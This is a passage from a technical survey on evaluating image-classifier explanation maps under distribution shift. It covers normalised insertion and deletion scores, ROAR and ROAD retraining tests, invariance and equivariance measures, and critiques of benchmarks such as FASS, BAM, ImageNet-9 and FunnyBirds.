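With halved logits, dividing the scores by the full-picture confidence makes the map look better on insertion and worse on deletion. Without the division, both scores get worse, so a worse result on both doesn't prove that the map got worse. Division also becomes unreliable when the full-picture confidence is low. At a confidence of 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the area changes the result by 0.5.

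Another remedy is to compare the map with a random ordering of the same regions. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) recommends this after finding that faithfulness scores for text classifiers can mislead on data from another domain. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) adopts the random baseline along with normalised scores. If random orderings average 0.50 on the four-region picture, the map's insertion score is 0.1875 higher. Halving every confidence halves this difference, so subtracting the random score doesn't solve the original problem. Dividing by the random score gives 1.375 before and after the halving.

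### How much evidence the model uses

Neither kind of division corrects for a change in how many regions the classifier relies on. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect with two models that each output a weighted sum of four features. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. With every feature set to 1, both models output 1, and the correct attribution of each feature is its weight. The researchers remove the features in order of importance and average the total drop in output after each removal, so a larger average is better. The drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for the first model, which average 0.75, and 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for the second, which average 0.90. Both attributions are correct, but the model that relies mostly on one feature scores higher.

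Dividing by the full output changes nothing here, because that output is 1 for both models. Dividing by the score for a random order, an average drop of 0.625 for both, gives 1.20 and 1.44, so the gap remains. A single classifier could show a similar gap under a shift. It might recognise a clean duck by the bill alone but need the bill, wing and tail together on a noisy copy. Even a perfect map would then get a worse insertion score on the copy, because confidence would rise only once all three were visible.

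Edin and colleagues' remedy is to find the best and worst scores that any ordering could get on that input and place the map between them:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}$$

Both perfect attributions now score 1. An exact calculation has to try every ordering, and there are 24 orderings of four features but more than 10⁶² of 49 superpixels. Edin and colleagues therefore offer a beam search as well, which builds orderings step by step and keeps only the most promising ones. Keeping five orderings at each step was enough for most of their text datasets, but one dataset needed 1,000. With images, the best ordering found may score well because the classifier behaves oddly on half-covered pictures, which would make the ceiling unreliable.

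### A changed prediction

If noise changes the classifier's prediction from "duck" to "goose", the maps for the two predictions explain different classes. Explaining "duck" for both images makes the maps comparable, but the classifier's confidence in "duck" on the noisy image may be only 0.10. The insertion score for that image will then probably be low however good the map is.

Keeping only prediction-preserving pairs, in which the classifier predicts the same class for both images, removes many such problems. However, the remaining pairs are easier than average, because a photograph in which the bird is large and sharp is more likely to keep its predicted class when noise is added. An invented example has 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and assumes that the true loss of faithfulness is known for every picture, which it never is in practice.

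| | Light noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of faithfulness on each easy pair | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Loss of faithfulness on each hard pair | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Easy pairs that keep their prediction | 60 | 60 |
| Hard pairs that keep their prediction | 30 | 5 |
| Average loss over all 100 pairs | 0.052 | 0.078 |
| Average loss over the pairs kept | 0.047 | 0.039 |

Heavy noise does more damage to both easy and hard pairs, but it looks less harmful in the filtered average because most of the hard pairs have dropped out. Comparing two classifiers has the same problem, since the more accurate one usually keeps more of the hard pairs and so may look worse.

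The researcher can make the noise levels comparable by using only pairs that keep their prediction at every level. If the same five hard pairs do so at both levels, the average loss rises from 0.026 to 0.039, which is the right direction, but 60 of the 65 pairs are easy. The researcher can also average the easy and hard pairs separately and weight them 60 to 40. This gives the true averages here only because all hard pairs lose the same amount. In practice, the hard pairs that keep their prediction are probably the easiest of the hard ones. Researchers should therefore always report the share of pairs that keep their prediction next to the score.

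Some researchers instead keep only images that are classified correctly. Nourelahi and colleagues ran their comparison on 2,000 images that both versions of a network labelled correctly, then repeated it on 2,000 random images and got similar results. Testing both sets is a useful check. For paired images, this filter is stricter than necessary, because it also removes pairs where the classifier calls a duck a goose both times. The two maps in such a pair still explain the same prediction, and an explanation of a repeated mistake may be especially useful to the person fixing the classifier.

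### Masking as a second shift

The insertion and deletion metrics use the classifier's outputs on images with large parts blanked out. Its training data probably included few such images, so even the score for an in-distribution photograph depends on OOD inputs. Masking a noisy counterpart combines two shifts, the noise and the masking, and their effects need not be additive.

Suppose a model's confidence in "duck" is 0.90 on a clean photograph and 0.70 on its noisy copy. Masking a random half of the picture lowers it to 0.60 on the clean version and 0.20 on the noisy one. Noise alone lowers confidence by 0.20 and masking alone by 0.30, but together they lower it by 0.70, which is 0.20 more than the sum of the separate drops. That extra drop would lower insertion scores on the noisy copy, even though no explanation map was used to choose the masked half.

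Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar images reduce a network's accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a constant colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it.

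Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result. The researchers compute a map for every training and test picture, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. If the map is good, this should remove useful information, so lower accuracy after retraining is better. They repeat this for several fractions of pixels and train five networks each time. In a small artificial test with 16 features, only four of them informative, they removed the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the 12 uninformative features were gone.

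In ROAR tests on photographs, three common methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random choice of pixels. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one the maps explain, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature has been removed. For example, a bird's bill and eye may each identify the species, while the original network uses only the bill. A correct map highlights the bill, so ROAR removes it. The retrained network can then learn to use the eye and stay accurate, which gives the correct map a poor score.

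ROAR has a further drawback for paired benchmarks. If the researcher retrains the network on the noisy counterparts, those images are no longer OOD. Retraining on masked originals and testing on masked counterparts would avoid this, but the scores would still come from a different network than the original.

### Filling the gaps less visibly

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another fault in ROAR. The shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, removing the pixels that a good map marks as important leaves a hole on the object's side, and a retrained network can use the hole's position to answer correctly. On CIFAR-10, a network they trained on the masks alone reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full pictures.

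Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise. Filling pixels this way makes the removed area much harder to detect.

The new fill also made the results more consistent. With a constant fill colour and retraining, the ranking of explanation methods when the most important pixels were removed first had a correlation of −0.01 with the ranking when the least important were removed first. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. This cut the time to evaluate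 one method from more than an hour to 33 seconds. ROAD is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, reports it as a check on leakage.

ROAD may still work less well on one side of a pair. An average of neighbouring pixels blends into a clean photograph, but in a very noisy copy it could leave a smooth patch that the classifier can detect. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to find the filled pixels, and a benchmark could check for this problem by running the same test on both the originals and the counterparts.

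Neither ROAR nor ROAD removes the influence of the map's shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred existing maps, which cannot add any information about the classifier. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. They also randomly removed 90% of each picture in CUB, the bird collection, and retrained the classifier. Accuracy was 62% when they removed scattered pixels and 5% when they removed a single block. A shift that makes maps smoother could therefore improve these scores without making the maps more faithful. For the same reason, a random baseline should remove areas of about the same shape as the map does.

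### What a drop under masking means

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, dispute part of the case for retraining. Hooker and colleagues say that without retraining, researchers can't tell whether accuracy fell because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal reply that a model trained on such altered inputs would be a different model, and that for the original model the cause is clear, because the researcher replaced some features and the replacement changed its output.

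Hase and colleagues object that a model's responses to unfamiliar inputs depend on things people don't expect an explanation to reflect, such as the random numbers from which training started. For example, a classifier might learn the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a mask symbol. That symbol never appeared in training, so the classifier's response to it, and therefore the explanation, depends largely on those random starting numbers and the training settings. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned because readers take them to show what the model learned from data.

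This explains the fault better, but it doesn't make the original scores valid. A reader of the map wants to know what the model used in the whole picture. A drop after masking shows how the model responds to a picture with a grey rectangle in it, which may be poor evidence of that.

Hase and colleagues' solution is to train the model, during its normal training, on every text and on a copy with most of the words masked at random. Test accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points. Explanation scores often got worse. On one dataset, removing the words marked by the best explanations from a random search lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 55.8 points and the new model's by 31.6. They think some of the high scores on ordinary models arise because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words whose removal pushes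 confidence to an extreme. The same approach could work for images, and unlike ROAR it can score a single explanation. In a paired benchmark, it would make masking familiar to the model and leave the noise unfamiliar, as long as the researcher masks only originals during training. The results apply to the model trained this way, so they are most useful if that is also the model in use.

### What goes wrong with retraining

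Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, offer an explanation for ROAR's surprising results. ROAR removes the regions with the highest scores first, so regions with negative scores stay in the picture, and these can still help identify the class. Suppose a classifier is undecided between two birds of prey, a kite and an eagle, with both logits at 0. Showing the wing raises the kite's logit by 0.5 and the eagle's by 2. The wing is some evidence for a kite, but the softmax lowers confidence in "kite" from 50% to 18%, so the wing gets a negative score. ROAR leaves the wing in the picture, and the new network learns to recognise kites by it. Accuracy stays high, so the map gets a bad result even though it was correct. Cai and colleagues call this the Sign issue.

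They suggest keeping the highest-ranked regions and removing the rest, so that higher accuracy after retraining indicates a better explanation. One version retrains only the network's last layer, on a tenth of the training data, to save time and stay closer to the original network. With 90% of the features removed, ROAR ranked all three methods they tested below random on three small datasets. When they kept the most important 10% instead, Integrated Gradients came first each time.

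Cai and colleagues take this as support for their test, because theory favours Integrated Gradients. That is weak support, since a method with good theoretical properties can still give poor maps for a particular network, as happened in their own larger experiment. There they scored each method by the gap in accuracy between keeping the most relevant regions and removing them, so higher scores are better. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on a ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on SwinT, a newer type of network, where it was barely distinguishable from random. A smoothed version scored about 30 on both. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the most important pixels and found that it hardly separated the methods.

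For a paired benchmark, retraining only the last layer on masked originals looks like a reasonable compromise. It leaves most of the explained network unchanged, makes masking less unfamiliar, and keeps noise or any other shift under test out of the training data. The earlier layers would still respond to masking as before, so some of the shift caused by masking would remain.

No single metric is generally accepted. Klein and colleagues tested whether faithfulness metrics agreed on a method's rank significantly more than random rankings would. On image data, the metrics did so in 44% of tests on average, and in only 33% for Integrated Gradients. One faithfulness score may therefore fall on the counterparts while another does not.

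## The same photograph altered by noise, rotation or compression

Transformed counterparts are the easiest kind to make, because a short program can turn any labelled photograph into an image-level pair. The researcher chooses an operation and its strength, then checks that the label still holds. If the operation moves the object, the researcher also aligns the two explanation maps before comparing them, because misalignment can make a good explanation method look bad.

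### Choosing an alteration and its strength

ImageNet-C is a widely used, ready-made set of ImageNet's validation photographs altered by 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. None of the 15 rotates or shifts the whole picture, so researchers testing geometric changes usually make their own altered copies.

Rotation and noise are measured in different units, so it is hard to say when two alterations are equally strong. Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, matched alterations by their effect on the classifier, choosing for each a range of strengths over which classification performance fell by about 10%. A rotation and a darkening that lower performance equally can then be compared. The match holds only for the classifier used, since a more robust network would need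 stronger alterations to show the same 10% drop.

They also excluded alterations that would change the correct label, which vary with the task. Turning a picture upside down changes a 6 into a 9, but it doesn't affect whether the picture shows a duck. Changing the hue is harmless for telling ducks from cars, but it can remove the red that identifies a male cardinal. One way to check the labels is to show people the altered pictures without the originals and weaken the alterations until they name the birds correctly.

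An altered picture isn't always out-of-distribution. Many networks are trained on pictures that have been randomly rotated, cropped or brightened, a practice known as data augmentation. A slightly rotated picture is in-distribution for a network trained on similar rotations. A benchmark therefore has to state which alterations were included in the network's training.

### Maps that should stay and maps that should move

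Noise and compression don't move the object in a photograph, so a map of the same evidence should stay in the same place. Rotation does move the object, and the map should rotate with it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) defines these two requirements exactly. An explanation e(x) of picture x is invariant to an alteration g if e(gx) = e(x), where gx is the altered picture. It is equivariant if e(gx) = g e(x), which means that the altered picture's map equals the original map altered in the same way.

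Real maps rarely match exactly, so Crabbé and van der Schaar measure how close they come, averaged over a set G of alterations:

$$\mathrm{Equiv}_G(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \cos\big(e(gx),\; g\,e(x)\big)$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other. The invariance score has the same form, with e(x) in place of g e(x).

Suppose a picture has four cells in a row and an explanation map marks only the second, (0, 1, 0, 0). If the picture is shifted one cell to the right, a method that follows the object gives (0, 0, 1, 0). It scores 1 on equivariance, which compares the maps after undoing the shift, and 0 on invariance, which compares them directly. A method that always marks the second cell gets the opposite scores, so a direct comparison favors it even though it ignores the image.

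Crabbé and van der Schaar apply these scores to classifiers that are themselves invariant, so that f(gx) = f(x) for every picture. For gradient maps, the chain rule then shows why equivariance follows. Suppose the alteration only rearranges the pixels, which a permutation matrix P can describe. Differentiating f(Px) = f(x) gives

$$P^{\top}\,\nabla f(Px) = \nabla f(x), \quad\text{so}\quad \nabla f(Px) = P\,\nabla f(x)$$

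because the transpose of a permutation matrix is its inverse. The gradients move with the pixels. Integrated Gradients has the same property if the alteration leaves its baseline unchanged, as any rearrangement does to an all-black image.

Flips, quarter turns and shifts that wrap around the edge only rearrange pixels. Rotating an image by 18 degrees isn't a rearrangement, because the program must blend neighbouring pixels to fill the new grid. An ordinary shift isn't one either, since it pushes some pixels out of the picture. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover many of the geometric changes that benchmarks use.

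Some methods change their explanation of an altered picture even when the classifier is exactly invariant to the alteration. One test used FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and a network whose output doesn't change when the picture shifts with wrap-around. The network predicted "T-shirt" with exactly the same probability before and after a shift, but the map from Gradient SHAP changed. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute this to the random baselines used by Gradient SHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients. Random baselines can also produce two different maps for the same unaltered picture. A benchmark could run the method twice on each original and compare the maps to show how much of the instability is unrelated to the alteration. LIME needs the same control because it greys out superpixels at random.

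Small departures from invariance in a classifier can have large effects on its attribution maps. Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced a layer that averages over positions with one that keeps them separate, and trained the network on shifted pictures. Its predictions were still almost invariant, but the equivariance of its attribution maps fell markedly. This is possible because two functions can have nearly equal values but very different slopes. For example, x and x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes differ by as much as 10. So when a shift barely changes the prediction but the map doesn't move with the picture, the map may accurately reflect a difference in how the network responds to small changes in the two pictures.

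### Maps that drift while the prediction holds

Tětková and Hansen ran this kind of comparison on ImageNet photographs. They drew 500 at random and kept those that the network classified correctly, which left 391 for their main ResNet-50. They then altered each photograph at evenly spaced strengths. Changes to brightness, hue and saturation should leave the explanation map unchanged, while rotation, scaling and translation should transform it in the same way as the photograph. For these geometric changes, they applied the same transformation to the original's map and compared it with the altered photograph's map, using only the area visible in both.

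The comparison gives one curve of the correlation between the maps at each strength and another of the classifier's probability for the correct class. Tětková and Hansen shifted each curve to start at 1 for the unaltered picture, took the area under it, and divided the correlation area by the probability area. If the areas were 0.45 and 0.90, the result would be 0.50. Values below 1 mean that the map changed more than the prediction did. These are some of the results, rounded to two decimals:

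| Method | Brightness | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Scaling | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| LRP (EpsilonPlusFlat) | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Guided Backprop is a gradient method that blocks negative signals passing back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back one layer at a time and divides it among each layer's inputs. The table shows one of the three LRP versions tested.

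The differences between methods are large, and comparing them within a column is fair because the classifier's probabilities are the same for every method. The value 1 is a less natural dividing line, since a correlation of 0.9 and a probability at 0.9 of its starting value aren't equal losses. Comparisons across columns also need care, because rotating a map blends its pixels. This degrades a finely speckled gradient map more than a smooth one, so part of the drop for rotation may come from the resampling. Resampling probably can't explain the whole drop, because a shift by whole pixels needs no blending and plain gradients still did much worse on translation than on brightness.

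The main network was trained on heavily augmented pictures, so many of these copies may have been somewhat familiar to it. Tětková and Hansen therefore trained a second ResNet-50 with only random cropping, flipping and erasing. The maps were almost equally stable for both networks under brightness changes, so familiarity with altered pictures evidently did little to stabilise them.

Tětková and Hansen also tested faithfulness, using a deletion test that blackened up to 20% of the pixels. All three versions of LRP did well on both stability and faithfulness. Guided Backprop was about as stable as the best of them but scored low on faithfulness. Their explanation, from earlier work by Nie and colleagues, is that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the image and depends little on the network. A method that mostly reconstructs the image will produce an explanation that rotates with it, regardless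 of what the classifier used.

### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) published a larger benchmark, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS), in April 2026. They used 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects. They altered the images by rotation, translation, brightening, noise and JPEG compression, each at a single strength. They tested Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LIME on four networks. ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny are convolutional, while ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another.

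FASS keeps only prediction-preserving pairs and measures three kinds of similarity between the two maps:

- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and is 1 for identical maps.
- Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of importance of all the pixels.
- The Jaccard overlap takes the most important pixels of each map and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either.

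The FASS score is the plain average of the three. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM gets 0.885, 0.966 and 0.314, which average 0.722. Integrated Gradients gets 0.706, 0.603 and 0.060, for a score of 0.457.

According to the paper's appendix, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale each rank correlation ρ to (ρ + 1)/2 before averaging, so 0.5 stands for a random order. The published scores equal the average of the three published columns, so the correlation column must already be on the new scale. On that reading, Grad-CAM's 0.966 is a correlation of 0.93, but the 0.603 for Integrated Gradients is only 0.21, and LIME's 0.582 is 0.16. A correlation of 0.16 is close to no agreement, although the paper describes LIME's ranking as comparatively well preserved.

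### Three alterations that left almost nothing to compare

The appendix lists the share of pairs that kept their prediction for each network. Averaged over the four networks, the percentages are:

| Collection | Rotation | Translation | Brightness | Noise | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55.3 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 71.2 | under 0.1 |
| COCO | 57.8 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 76.1 | 3.0 |
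| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 20.0 | under 0.1 |

The summary figures in the main paper don't match this table. The paper reports 63.3% for ImageNet "averaged across models and perturbations", but that is the average for rotation and noise alone. The average over all five alterations is about 25%. The paper also reports 30.9% for rotation across the three collections, while the appendix data give 49.3%. Counting ImageNet as zero produces the lower figure, and would also explain why the paper gives 0.0% as the lowest value for rotation when every network in the appendix keeps at least 20.8% of its predictions.

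The near-zero entries are a more serious problem. With 1,000 classes, two random predictions would agree about 0.1% of the time, so on ImageNet the networks' answers to a brightened copy apparently had nothing to do with their answers to the original. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute the low figures to saturated pixels, compression blocks and the black border left by translation. Brightening multiplied pixel values by 1.5, which adds at most 85 to any pixel on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Tětková and Hansen changed brightness by up to 95 on the same scale and lost only about 10% of performance on the same type of network. They also translated pictures with a black border, and found that filling it differently made a negligible difference. The two studies' alterations and training weren't identical, but a gap this wide suggests an error in how the FASS program prepared the three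 kinds of copy. Until someone rules that out, the scores for translation, brightness and JPEG are best ignored.

FASS uses pretrained networks without training them further on each collection, which causes problems with the other two, CIFAR-10 and COCO. CIFAR-10 pictures are enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 and given to networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If noise changes the answer from one breed of terrier to another, FASS discards the pair, although both pictures would be labelled "dog" in CIFAR-10. COCO has 80 classes, and a network needs a new final layer to predict them. The paper describes no training for that layer, and without it the layer's weights would be random and the network's answers arbitrary. Arbitrary answers can still be consistent, for example if the network gives most pictures the same class. That may be why ResNet-50 kept 88.1% of its predictions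 under rotation on COCO, compared with 58.8% on ImageNet, whose classes it was trained to predict.

### What holds up in the FASS results

Rotation and noise left enough pairs to analyse. These are the average FASS scores over the four networks, calculated from the appendix:

| Method | ImageNet: rotation | ImageNet: noise | COCO: rotation | COCO: noise | CIFAR-10: rotation | CIFAR-10: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
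| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Grad-CAM has the highest score in every column and in each of the 24 combinations of network, collection and alteration behind them. This is the study's best-supported result, although its exact size is uncertain. The main paper gives Grad-CAM an ImageNet average of 0.722 across four networks, but it also reports a score of 0.790 for the least stable of them, so the two figures can't both be right.

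Grad-CAM's lead doesn't necessarily mean that it explains better. Its maps in FASS start as a 7 by 7 grid, with each cell covering 32 by 32 pixels. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that this coarseness absorbs small disturbances. Averaging the Integrated Gradients maps over the same grid before comparing them would show how much of the lead is due to resolution. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also state that FASS doesn't measure faithfulness.

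Coarse maps have another advantage under rotation if nobody rotates the maps back. The paper describes no such step. Gajjar's project page, *FASS.app*, lists a step that aligns "perturbed and original inputs" but doesn't explain what it involves. Suppose the picture turns by 10 degrees about its centre. A bird's eye 80 pixels from the centre moves by 2 × 80 × sin 5°, or about 14 pixels. That is less than half the width of a Grad-CAM cell, so the coarse map changes little. On a pixel-level map, a bright spot a few pixels wide no longer overlaps its old position, so even a perfectly equivariant method would score lower.

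Misalignment would also lower all the rotation scores relative to the noise scores, which would bias the results towards another of Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's main conclusions, that rotation destabilises maps more than noise does for every method and collection. Tětková and Hansen did align their maps, and their results support a similar gap between geometric changes and changes of colour or brightness, but they didn't test noise. The gap isn't consistent within FASS. Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 and LIME on COCO each did worse under noise than under rotation on three of the four networks.

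Noise on ImageNet is the cleanest of the FASS conditions. Nothing moves, the final layer is the one the network learned with, and all four networks keep between 70% and 73% of their predictions, so they are compared on similar shares of the pictures. Grad-CAM leads here too, but by very different margins:

| Network | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.877 | 0.642 | 0.235 |
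| DenseNet-121 | 0.915 | 0.642 | 0.273 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.897 | 0.613 | 0.284 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.822 | 0.768 | 0.054 |

ViT-B/16 has the most stable maps of the four networks with Integrated Gradients and the least stable with Grad-CAM. This undercuts the paper's conclusion that stability depends primarily on the method and much less on the network. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* reports a similar reversal on chest X-rays with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM. InceptionV3 had the most stable maps with LayerCAM, with an overlap of 0.777, but its score was 17.3% lower with Grad-CAM++, where DenseNet201 came first. Someone choosing a method for its stability should therefore test it on the network they plan to use.

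### What no alteration changes

A photograph altered by noise, rotation or compression still shows the same object against the same background, however strong the alteration. Suppose a classifier recognises ducks by the pond. Every altered copy contains both the duck and the pond, so the prediction stays the same. A faithful explanation map marks the water each time, but a map that wrongly marks the duck can be just as stable. Altered copies therefore can't show whether a map would still mark what the classifier uses if the duck were standing on grass.

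Altered copies also preserve the photographer's framing. Many people put the bird in the middle of the frame, and it stays near the middle after a small rotation or a moderate shift. An explanation method biased towards the centre can therefore look reliable on every copy but fail on pictures from an automatic camera in which the bird is at the edge.

The altered copies also have the same mix of classes as the originals, so the mix can't account for a change in the average score. But if the collection has 90 mallards and 10 teals, and the classifier is later used at a lake where teals outnumber mallards, the average from the altered copies will mostly reflect results for mallards, the less common bird at the lake.

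## Changing one factor with swapped backgrounds, edited attributes and rendered scenes

To find out whether a classifier recognises ducks by the bird or by the pond, a researcher has to change one and keep the other fixed. If the classifier labels a picture "duck" when the bird is on water but not when the same bird is on grass, the water evidently mattered, so a faithful explanation map of the first picture should mark it. With pairs like this, the researcher can say what the map should mark before computing it.

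### Objects pasted onto other scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built the BAM dataset. They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of COCO photographs and pasted them at random positions onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. BAM has 1,000 pictures for each combination, or 100,000 in all. Every picture has an object label and a scene label, so the same pictures can train two classifiers. Each object appears equally often in every scene, so knowing the object doesn't help predict the scene.

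A dog in a bedroom should therefore matter to the object classifier but not to the scene classifier. Yang and Kim checked this before they tested any maps. When they removed the objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance level, while the scene classifier's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene classifier's accuracy fell to 9.8% and the object classifier's rose to 93.1%.

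Their model contrast score is the average attribution G over the object's pixels for the object classifier $f_o$, minus the same average for the scene classifier $f_s$:

$$\text{contrast} = G(f_o) - G(f_s)$$

If a method gives the dog's pixels an average score of 0.6 for the object classifier and 0.2 for the scene classifier, its contrast is 0.4. Subtracting matters because a method that scored every pixel zero would get a contrast of 0, but would look perfect if the test only checked for low scores on irrelevant dogs.

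Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the saliency-map methods. Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers, with dogs in one scene class for the first, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them cut accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. The drop was only from 95% to 93% when dogs appeared in all ten classes. Grad-CAM's highlighting of the dog weakened roughly in line with the shrinking accuracy drop, but Guided Backprop's maps still showed the dog's outline.

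A separate measure, the input dependence rate, uses only the scene classifier. It counts how often a map gives the dog less attribution than the patch of scene the dog covers, since only the patch is evidence for the scene. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, applied a similar idea to the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. Their collection, ImageNet-9, has nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, with 5,045 training and 450 test pictures each. A segmentation program cuts out the foreground object. The Mixed-Same version pastes it onto a background from another picture of the same class, and Mixed-Rand onto one from a random class. The object itself stays fixed. These are the accuracies of two ResNet-50 networks:

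| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Same minus Mixed-Rand | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Comparing Mixed-Rand directly with the originals would overstate the effect of a wrong-class background. The ImageNet network loses 19.9 points on Mixed-Rand, but it loses 13.9 points even when the new background comes from the right class. Cutting, pasting and the loss of the object's own surroundings account for those 13.9 points, and only the remaining 6.0 reflect a background of the wrong class.

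For 87.5% of foregrounds, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that led a classifier to predict the background's class. A faithful saliency map for that prediction should highlight the background. The paper shows saliency maps for only two pictures, and in these the maps for a network trained on Mixed-Rand highlighted more of the foreground than the maps for an ordinary network. ImageNet-9 therefore offers pairs with a measured background effect, but explanation methods still need to be scored on them.

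### Birds rendered from parts

Removing the beak from a photographed bird leaves a hole to fill, but a rendering program can draw the same bird without a beak. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses this approach with cartoon birds, each built from a neutral body and five parts chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. The species are 50 randomly chosen combinations out of a possible 2,592. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures. Lighting, viewpoint and background objects vary between pictures but stay fixed when a part is removed.

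Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from half of the training pictures, and counted every species that had all the remaining parts as equally correct. Because the classifier was trained on birds with missing parts, the counterparts are in-distribution, and removing a part doesn't add the second shift that masking does. FunnyBirds therefore tests whether a map follows a known change in in-distribution pictures. To test this under a shift, a researcher could add noise to both pictures of a pair and check whether the map still ranks the beak correctly.

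The importance of a part is the drop in the class's logit when the part is missing. A map's importance for the same part is the sum of its scores there. The correctness score is the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the five parts, rescaled as in FASS so that 0.5 means a random order:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
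| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

RISE on ViT-B/16 scores 0.79 for correctness, the highest of the 24 combinations of method and network that Hesse and colleagues tested, but that score corresponds to a correlation of only 0.58. The correlation for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 is 0.10, although its maps were the most stable in FASS. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may partly explain the low correlation, because the birds' parts are small. Most methods were better at finding the parts that mattered than at ranking them by importance.

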